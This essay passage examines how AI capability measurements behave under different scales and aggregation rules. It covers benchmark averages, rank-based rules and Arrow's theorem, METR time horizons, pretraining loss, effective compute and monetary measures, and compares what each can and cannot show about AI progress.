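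Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, so two models that fail every problem get the same score however much their abilities differ, and so do two models that pass every problem. A model family whose ability rises steadily will therefore seem to improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it moves through the benchmark's range of difficulty.

### A jump that depends on the metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, small language models scored near zero or no better than chance, while models above a certain size did well. They called these emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in performance came from how researchers had scored the answers.

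For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the power of ten.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
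| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one from each model to the next, but the last row seems to rise sharply around the fourth model. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but scores that gave credit for partly correct answers rose gradually. A larger test also showed that the small models' accuracy was low but above zero. They also produced "emergent" jumps in image models just by scoring them with all-or-nothing metrics.

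In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues narrowed this conclusion. They found that on some tasks models stay at chance level until their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, falls below a certain value. This threshold also appeared with smooth metrics, so changing the metric does not remove every jump.

The two lower rows of the table put the five models in the same order, and neither is the true scale of arithmetic ability. The choice between them depends on what the answer is for. An accountant needs every digit to be right, so the steep rise in the last row is a real rise in usefulness to an accountant, but it isn't evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the models.

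### Four rules for combining scores

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces Google DeepMind's scores for four models on 17 benchmarks. The table below shows three of those models and three benchmarks on which the usual ways of combining scores give different results.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Scale that the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro (reading computer screens) | 11.4 | 36.2 | 3.5 | |
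| SimpleQA Verified (recalling facts) | 54.5 | 29.3 | 34.9 | |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 21.6 | 13.7 | 26.5 | |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 29.2 | 26.4 | 21.6 | Interval, with one unit for all benchmarks |
| **Mean after dividing by Gemini's scores** | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.72 | Ratio, with a baseline that isn't arbitrary |
| **Mean after dividing by Claude's scores** | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.07 | The same |
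| **Geometric mean** | 23.8 | 24.4 | 14.8 | Ratio; units may differ between benchmarks |
| **Average rank (1 is best)** | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 | Ordinal, with a fixed set of systems |

Gemini comes first by the arithmetic mean and by average rank, and Claude comes first by the geometric mean. (Win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, gives the same order as average rank. Gemini wins four of its six comparisons, GPT-5.1 three and Claude two.)

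The arithmetic mean gives a percentage point the same weight on every benchmark. Adding a constant to everyone's score on one benchmark doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying those scores by a constant can. If ScreenSpot-Pro counts double, Claude leads Gemini by 28.9 to 24.7.

If we divide each system's scores by a baseline system's scores to make the benchmarks comparable, the ranking depends on which system we choose as the baseline. Claude comes out 45 per cent better than Gemini when Gemini is the baseline. But if we use Claude instead, Gemini comes out 25 per cent better than Claude, and even GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude.

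Philip Fleming and John Wallace described this problem in 1986, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, an article about tests of computer speed. Engineers used to divide each machine's running times by those of a reference machine and average the ratios, so the choice of reference could decide which machine won. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. If one system scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the baseline scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, then

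∛(x₁/z₁ × x₂/z₂ × x₃/z₃) = ∛(x₁x₂x₃) / ∛(z₁z₂z₃)

Changing the baseline divides every system's geometric mean by the same number, so it can't affect the systems' order or the ratios between their means. Claude's geometric mean is 1.03 times Gemini's under any baseline.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong for the purpose. Suppose computer A takes 1 second on one job and 100 seconds on another, while computer B takes 10 seconds on each. Their geometric means are equal, but A needs 101 seconds to finish both jobs and B needs 20. Fleming and Wallace accepted that a plain total is the right summary when the total is meaningful.

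The geometric mean also needs a true zero on every benchmark. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives a set of temperatures for which Paris has a higher geometric mean than Rome in Celsius and a lower one in Fahrenheit. The percentages of tasks passed and failed both have a true zero, but their geometric means can rank systems differently. Gemini does better on the geometric mean of failures, with 68.1 per cent to Claude's 73.0, but Claude does better on the geometric mean of passes. The arithmetic mean gives the same order for passes and failures.

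### AGI as a percentage

The claim that a model is a certain percentage of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is based on an average of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. The paper divides those skills into ten domains, adapted from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and makes each domain worth 10 points.

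| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 has about twice as many points as GPT-4, but that ratio depends on weighting the abilities equally. The two models tie on speed and memory retrieval, and GPT-5 scores two and a half times as much in mathematics. GPT-4 scores zero in reasoning, vision and hearing, so there is no ratio to calculate for those. Other weights could give any overall ratio from 1 upwards, and Hendrycks and colleagues grant that other weights would be reasonable.

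Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can earn 9 points for speed without being able to store new information, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also say the total "could be misleading", because a system with a total of 90 per cent and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

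Averages like these are even less reliable when the grades are coarse. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that averages grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale it describes as ordinal. An ordinal scale only ranks the grades, so the middle one could equally be 0.3, and that change could reverse the order of two systems.

Fourati keeps the ten domains but changes the average, so that strength in one domain can't fully make up for a gap in another. The proposal uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

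M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p becomes very negative. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, exponents of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 give 50, 40, 30 and 18. Fourati also averages the generalized mean over all exponents from −1 to 1.

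| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 a total of 58, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues.)

The exponent expresses an assumption about how much a point in a weak domain is worth compared with a point in a strong one. For the system with scores of 90 and 10, an extra point in the weak domain is worth the same as one in the strong domain when p = 1, 9 times as much when p = 0, and 81 times as much when p = −1. The right exponent depends on how abilities work together, which probably varies from job to job. For example, a system without long-term memory can translate a letter but would struggle to run a project for a month.

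Fourati supports the averaged score by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored 18 and 10 per cent. GPT-5's averaged score of 24 per cent is much closer to those results than 58 per cent is. This is weak evidence, because the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles.

If p is 0 or less, a single zero makes the whole score zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a score of 16 per cent, but replacing zeros with one per cent would give about 39 per cent, and one billionth would give about 8. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 per cent, while its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 percentage points.

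### Ranking instead of averaging

Average rank avoids these questions about units and zeros, since it uses only the order of the systems on each benchmark. Its cost is that the order of two systems can depend on a third. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and give an example with three models and nine tasks:

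- on four tasks the order is 1, 2, 3;
- on three tasks it is 2, 3, 1;
- on two tasks it is 3, 1, 2.

Models 1 and 2 tie, each winning 10 of its 18 head-to-head comparisons. Adding a fourth model that ranks just below model 2 on the first seven tasks and last on the other two breaks the tie. Model 2 beats the fourth model on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 leads by 19 wins to 16, even though nothing about the first three models has changed.

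This also happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models on a history test by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth and GPT-3.5 up to fourth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed.

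If we compare models two at a time and count which one wins on more benchmarks, a third model's scores can't affect the result, but we may not get a ranking. This happens with the three models in the earlier table if we replace Humanity's Last Exam with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark on which GPT-5.1 scores 47.6, Claude 42.8 and Gemini 32.6. Gemini then beats GPT-5.1 on two of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 beats Claude on two, and Claude beats Gemini on two.

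The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings alone can avoid both problems. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of task rankings into one overall ranking of three or more models. If such a rule puts one model above another whenever every task does, and orders any two models solely by how the tasks order those two, then a single task must determine the overall ranking. The arithmetic mean isn't subject to the theorem, because it uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. But it can do so only if gaps on different benchmarks share a unit, which is the assumption that rankings were meant to avoid.

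Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real benchmarks are, using seven that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They looked for changes that would alter the final ranking without altering the order of models on any task. For win rates, they added weaker models. For averages, they imagined replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same factor, which amounts to changing the task's unit. The more the order of models differed between tasks, the more the final ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. A benchmark that repeated a single task would be perfectly stable, but it would provide no more information than that task alone.

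These figures are close to the worst case, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that did the most damage. Gordienko and colleagues measured how often majority comparisons give a consistent ranking in practice. They treated metrics such as accuracy and speed as voters, and tried many combinations of models and metrics on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In 51 subjects they found at least one set of three models that beat one another in a circle. Yet 94 per cent of all the cases they tried gave a consistent ranking, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy the ranking was always consistent, and with one of accuracy and two of efficiency it was consistent 81 per cent of the time.

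They also explain why circles are fairly rare. If the models can be lined up, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each metric's scores peak at one point on the line and fall steadily on either side, then majority comparisons across an odd number of metrics always yield a ranking. Arrow's theorem still holds, but it concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real metrics don't produce them all.

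### Whether steps must be equal before averaging

Researchers in information retrieval have argued at length over whether it is valid to average search engine scores. One common score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the page, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Suppose engine A puts its first relevant result first for one query and fourth for another, while engine B puts it second both times. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.625 to 0.5, but B has the better average position, 2 to 2.5.

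Ferrante and colleagues argue that averaging requires an interval scale, and that reciprocal rank isn't one because its possible values are unevenly spaced. The score drops as much when the first relevant result moves from first place to second as when it moves from second place to not appearing at all. They propose replacing each value with its position in the list of possible values, so that neighbouring values are always one step apart. Doing this for several common scores, using data from search-engine evaluations, changed about 25 per cent of the verdicts on which systems were significantly different.

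Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that uneven steps are not a defect. A university might pay its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The average salary is still meaningful, because dollars measure pay whether or not the ranks are evenly spaced. Likewise, a search score can have uneven steps if it measures how useful a page of results is to its readers, and making the steps equal would distort it. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answer that an interval scale requires equally spaced objects, and that Moffat ignores whether conclusions still hold under permissible transformations.

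Moffat has the stronger argument about spacing. A thermometer with marks only at 0, 10 and 50 degrees still uses an interval scale, because its numbers reflect the real differences in temperature. Equally spaced objects help people construct such a scale from comparisons alone, but they aren't needed once something else has established the size of the steps. However, Moffat's defence of reciprocal rank needs evidence that second place is half as useful as first, and the user survey in the paper is imaginary. Until there is such evidence, Ferrante and colleagues are right that the verdict on engines A and B depends on an arbitrary choice.

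The choice of mean can change whether a technique appears to help. Ferrante and colleagues cite Robertson's observation that blind feedback, in which a search engine refines a query using its own top results, improves search according to the arithmetic mean of one standard score but harms it according to the geometric mean. Using the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the score's logarithm. Robertson thought that if neither the score nor its logarithm has equal intervals, neither conclusion is more valid than the other, and the two means measure different things.

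### Leaving the scores uncombined

Both sides of that dispute accept that some pages of search results are incomparable. If one page has relevant documents in first and fourth place and another has them in second and third, neither can be called better without an assumption about how people read the page. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies the same idea to optimisation algorithms. Their test criteria often have no common scale, so the paper keeps a partial order instead of a single ranking.

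A partial order ranks one AI model above another only if the first does at least as well on every benchmark and better on at least one. This requires no weights, common unit or exponent, but it often leaves two models unranked. Among the four models and 17 benchmarks that Fourati reproduces, it ranks only one of the six pairs, with Gemini 3 Pro above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also beats GPT-5.1 on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 is ahead by a tenth of a point on a coding benchmark, so the two are incomparable. Adding benchmarks makes this more likely. If two systems are equally likely to win each benchmark, the chance that one of them wins every benchmark is 1 in 4 with three benchmarks and 1 in 512 with ten. Treating very small gaps as ties would help, as long as the evaluator chooses the margin before seeing the results.

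Gordienko and colleagues suggest a compromise that gives a result more often. An evaluator starts with majority comparisons and reports a full ranking if the comparisons are consistent. If they aren't, the evaluator looks for one model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator reports a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. On 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, this method produced a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19. Someone who needs one model can pick from the shortlist by what matters most for the job.

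When a partial order does rank two models, the ranking is very robust. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of the domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and higher in seven. No choice of weights or exponent can put GPT-4 ahead, nor can any relabelling of the scores that preserves order within each domain. The size of GPT-5's lead still depends on the weights, the exponent and the labelling.

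## Scales in natural units: task length, prediction loss, computing power and money

Hours, bits, computing operations and dollars all have true zeros. Evaluators who report AI progress in these units avoid the arbitrary zeros of capability indices and the arbitrary weights of benchmark averages. A task that takes a person two hours is twice as long as one that takes an hour, in any unit of time. But a system that can do the two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as capable as a system that can do only the one-hour task.

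### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of this kind in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's current version, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses a larger set of tasks than the original. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure:

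1. METR collects tasks, now 228 of them, mostly in software engineering. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.
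3. The AI model attempts each task without help. How long the model takes doesn't count.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose t is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.7. The log-odds are zero when log₂ t is 6, so the model succeeds half the time on 64-minute tasks, and its 50 per cent horizon is 64 minutes. On 16-minute tasks the log-odds are 1.4, a success rate of 80 per cent, so its 80 per cent horizon is 16 minutes. On 256-minute tasks the success rate is 20 per cent.

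GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5's is 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's is 719 minutes. METR's public chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Using more tasks and newer models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and calls this "twice as fast in log space". The words "in log space" matter because even the old seven-month trend speeds up when measured in minutes gained per year, since each doubling adds twice as many minutes as the one before.

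### Minutes or doublings

The time horizon grew by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which is more than the 293 minutes between zero and Opus 4.5. If minutes measured amounts of capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis, in the essay on y-axes discussed earlier, argues from cases like this that capability can't be proportional to time horizon. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The results look more reasonable when counted in doublings. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is 6.2 doublings above GPT-4.

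Lewis's positive argument for the logarithm is that the time a person needs tends to multiply, not add, as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication table answers a multiplication question at once, while a child who has to calculate takes much longer. The same adult might need weeks for an examination question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. Psychologists find that completion times usually follow a bell curve only after one takes their logarithms, and they commonly model a person's ability as a factor that multiplies the time. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, then an AI model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will show exponential growth in its time horizon, and the exponential would come from how human time depends on difficulty rather than from how AI improves.

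The raw scores are consistent with this. Lewis finds that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 per cent of METR's tasks it completes, so exponentiating an ordinary benchmark score nearly reproduces METR's exponential curve.

Task length also depends on whose working time is measured. METR found that its own engineers did some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the engineers it had hired. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, every horizon would fall by a factor of ten and the ratios between models would stay the same. But if their advantage grew with task length, so that their time rose as the 0.8 power of the hired engineers' time, the ratio between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 would drop from 2.45 to 2.05. A time horizon is therefore on a ratio scale when it measures the working time of one stated group of people. As a measure of ability, it is at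 best on a log-interval scale, where the figure of 2.45 depends on the choice of group but the ratio between two doubling times, such as 3.5 months and seven, does not.

Equal multiplications of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale is also partly conventional, because its intervals come from the logistic curve, but their result still counts against treating doublings as equal steps of ability across the whole range.

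The case for raw time is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and "can do tasks twice as long" is a reasonable first guess at "can do twice as much paid work". The guess works only if the amount of paid work AI can do grows in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. If half of all paid hours went to tasks of up to an hour, 30 per cent to tasks of one to eight hours, and the rest to longer ones, raising the horizon eightfold, from one hour to eight, would increase the work within reach from 50 to 80 per cent, a factor of only 1.6. The record so far doesn't suggest proportionality either. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software developers first found that AI slowed them by about 20 per cent and later found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20 per cent.

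### A failure rate for each hour of work

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 a model that would give the ratio of two horizons a real meaning. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of going irrecoverably wrong in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional horizon length h:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes would complete 71 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80 per cent on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of 52 seconds. Doing two half-hour tasks in a row is as hard as doing a single one-hour task, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Task lengths therefore add like the lengths of rods laid end to end, and an agent with twice the horizon fails half as often per hour of work.

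This is about as good a definition of "twice as good" as AI evaluation offers, and it can be tested. If the failure rate is constant, an improvement must multiply the horizon by the same factor at every success rate. From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.45-fold, but by Lewis's figures the 80 per cent horizon grew only 1.4-fold. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult, which is also hard to reconcile with the model. It predicts that an agent with a 30-minute horizon should complete 95 per cent of two-minute tasks and half of 30-minute ones. Ord presented the model as a rough fit to the early data, and noted that people's success falls more slowly than it predicts, perhaps because they notice and repair their mistakes.

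METR makes narrower claims for its measure than many of its readers do. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, explained in a note for METR (2026) that a time horizon is the amount of sequential human labour an AI system can replace on tasks of this kind, not how long the system can work on its own. He also thinks people overstate how precise the numbers are. *The Autonomous Frontier* reports an interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which easily contains the later estimate for Opus 4.6.

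One reason for the imprecision is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range where the best models stood in 2025. Another is the choice of people who were timed, whom Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes as a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. Estimating the hours instead of timing people is also imprecise. When Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long human programmers would need for various code changes, the models closely agreed on how to rank the changes, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR's results also don't settle what kind of growth is under way. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four growth curves fit those results about equally well, but their forecasts diverge.

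### Prediction loss

Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, called a token, and only afterwards train it to solve problems and follow instructions. The first stage is called pretraining, and prediction loss measures how well it went. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the calculation uses the probability it assigned to the fourth. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token in a text. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to two tokens that did come next, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. This number is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

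A loss of zero means that the model was certain of every token and always right. Ratios between losses are meaningful too, because a good predictor can be used to compress text, and half the loss on the same text means a compressed file half as long.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use prediction loss to compare models and to set shared safety limits. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. As a first step, OpenAI published its own models' losses on a fixed sample of its internal code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative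 abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

The loss fell by 16 per cent from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, but nobody would say that their capabilities differ by 16 per cent, so a ratio of losses is not a ratio of capabilities. One could subtract the part of the loss that no model could avoid. Every text has such a floor above zero, because even a perfect predictor can't predict which of two equally good names a programmer will give a variable. But the floor is unknown, as Pachocki concedes according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026). Near the floor, a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in intelligence. Subtracting an unknown constant also turns a ratio scale into an interval scale. If the floor is 0.3, GPT-4 has 1.3 times as much avoidable loss as the newer model, and if it is 0.6, GPT-4 has 1.9 times as much.

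For finished systems, loss doesn't even get the order right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, though nearly three years and an enormous difference in ability separate them. Nearly all of that progress came after pretraining, above all from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress this accounts for more generally, using 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. (He also gives an extreme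 case in which loss and ability come apart completely. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.)

Comparing loss between companies is even harder, because loss per token depends on how each company splits text into tokens. If one company splits a word into two tokens with a loss of 0.5 each and another keeps it whole with a loss of 1.0, the two models predict the word equally well, but the second has twice the loss per token. When Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units, so only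 the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

### A sevenfold acceleration

The shape of OpenAI's curve attracted the most attention. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The unknown floor doesn't affect this ratio, but replacing the loss with some function of it does. The table below converts the two rates into other scales, taking 0.90 as a typical loss for the first period and 0.80 for the second.

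| Scale | Change per year before | Change per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (e raised to the loss) | 0.054 | 0.347 | 6.4 |
| Loss | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 |
| Logarithm of the loss above a floor of 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.312 | 8.5 |
| Logarithm of the loss above a floor of 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.780 | 10.6 |

The last two rows have a physical meaning. According to the usual scaling laws, the loss above the floor falls as a fixed power of the computing power used in training. If so, those rows compare how fast OpenAI's models moved along the logarithm of computing power, with better methods counted as extra computing power. The acceleration is large in every row, though its size varies by two-thirds between rows. It would disappear only if a drop of 0.01 were worth just a seventh as much at 0.80 as at 0.90, whereas most researchers expect later drops to be harder to achieve and worth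 more.

It is less clear what the acceleration shows about capability, because OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, the MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December research note in which METR tentatively explains this mismatch by differences in how much models benefit from writing longer outputs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of research at once, which would make the acceleration mostly catching up. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

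### Effective compute and efficiency ratios

Researchers often measure progress by the computing power it saves. If a new method needs 25 units of computation to reach a level that the old method reached with 100, its efficiency gain is 4. Epoch AI defines effective compute as this gain multiplied by the computation a developer uses, so a training run three times as large with methods four times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three fairly consistent estimates that better methods alone multiply efficiency by about three or four a year.

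Effective compute has a ratio scale as long as a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in training runs of every size. If the factor is 2 in small runs and 10 in large ones, the measured gain depends on the size of the run. Nobody can check the factor for frontier runs against an old method, because nobody has run the old method at that size.

The slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 7 to 11 points on the present ECI scale, whatever the starting level. Ratios of effective compute therefore correspond to differences on a capability index, much as ratios of time horizon do, so twelve times the effective compute doesn't mean twelve times the capability.

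Efficiency ratios can also describe how well a system does research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the comparison tested judgement rather than programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

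The factor of 2.3 is a ratio of computing power, not of research ability. If experiments are the bottleneck, a laboratory can get results with the same machines that would otherwise take 2.3 times as many. If every doubling of the experimental budget brings the same additional improvement, a factor of 2.3 is worth 1.2 such improvements, but the size of each improvement is unknown. The factor would have been larger in a comparison with the median expert instead of the best.

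### Money

Money has a ratio scale and measures something people care about directly. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer, published in 2025, consists of freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, and a model's score is the amount it would have earned. A model that earns $400,000 has completed jobs worth twice as much as those completed by one that earns $200,000.

But a price reflects more than the difficulty of a job. Clients pay more for urgent work and for skills that few freelancers have, and prices fall once machines can do the work. If competition between models drives the price of translating a document from $100 down to $1, a model that translates it is as capable as before, but its output is worth a hundredth as much. Benchmarks can also overstate what a client would accept. According to a summary in its *Notes*, METR found that maintainers would have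 rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed one coding benchmark's tests.

Willingness to pay for a better model measures its advantage over the alternatives. Suppose model A saves a firm $1,000 a month and model B saves it $1,100. If A is free, the firm will pay up to $100 a month for B. If A is no longer available, the firm will pay up to $1,100 a month, although B hasn't changed.

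Counts of output have a related problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In another of METR's notes, Kwa argues that on standard economic assumptions this implies only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Output should grow more than productivity because, when code becomes easier to write, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth the trouble before. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because a doubling of unemployment or revenue matters in itself. But they measure the effects of capability in a particular economy, and those effects can lag years behind the capability.

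### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Safety decisions already depend on a ratio of speeds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

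The public graph uses the company's own version of the ECI, so speed there means index points gained per year. This figure depends on how one draws the trend, as well as on whether the index has equal intervals. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year and redraws the graph with a sudden jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a steeper line. That version also fits the data well, and its later slope is only 1.63 times the earlier one.

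The ratio can change with the scale. Epoch AI found that the earlier industry-wide acceleration in 2024 was a speed-up of 90 per cent in ECI points but only 40 per cent in METR's time horizon. The estimated breakpoints were six months apart and both figures are uncertain, so measurement error may explain part of the difference. But if both were interval scales of the same ability, the two figures should agree.

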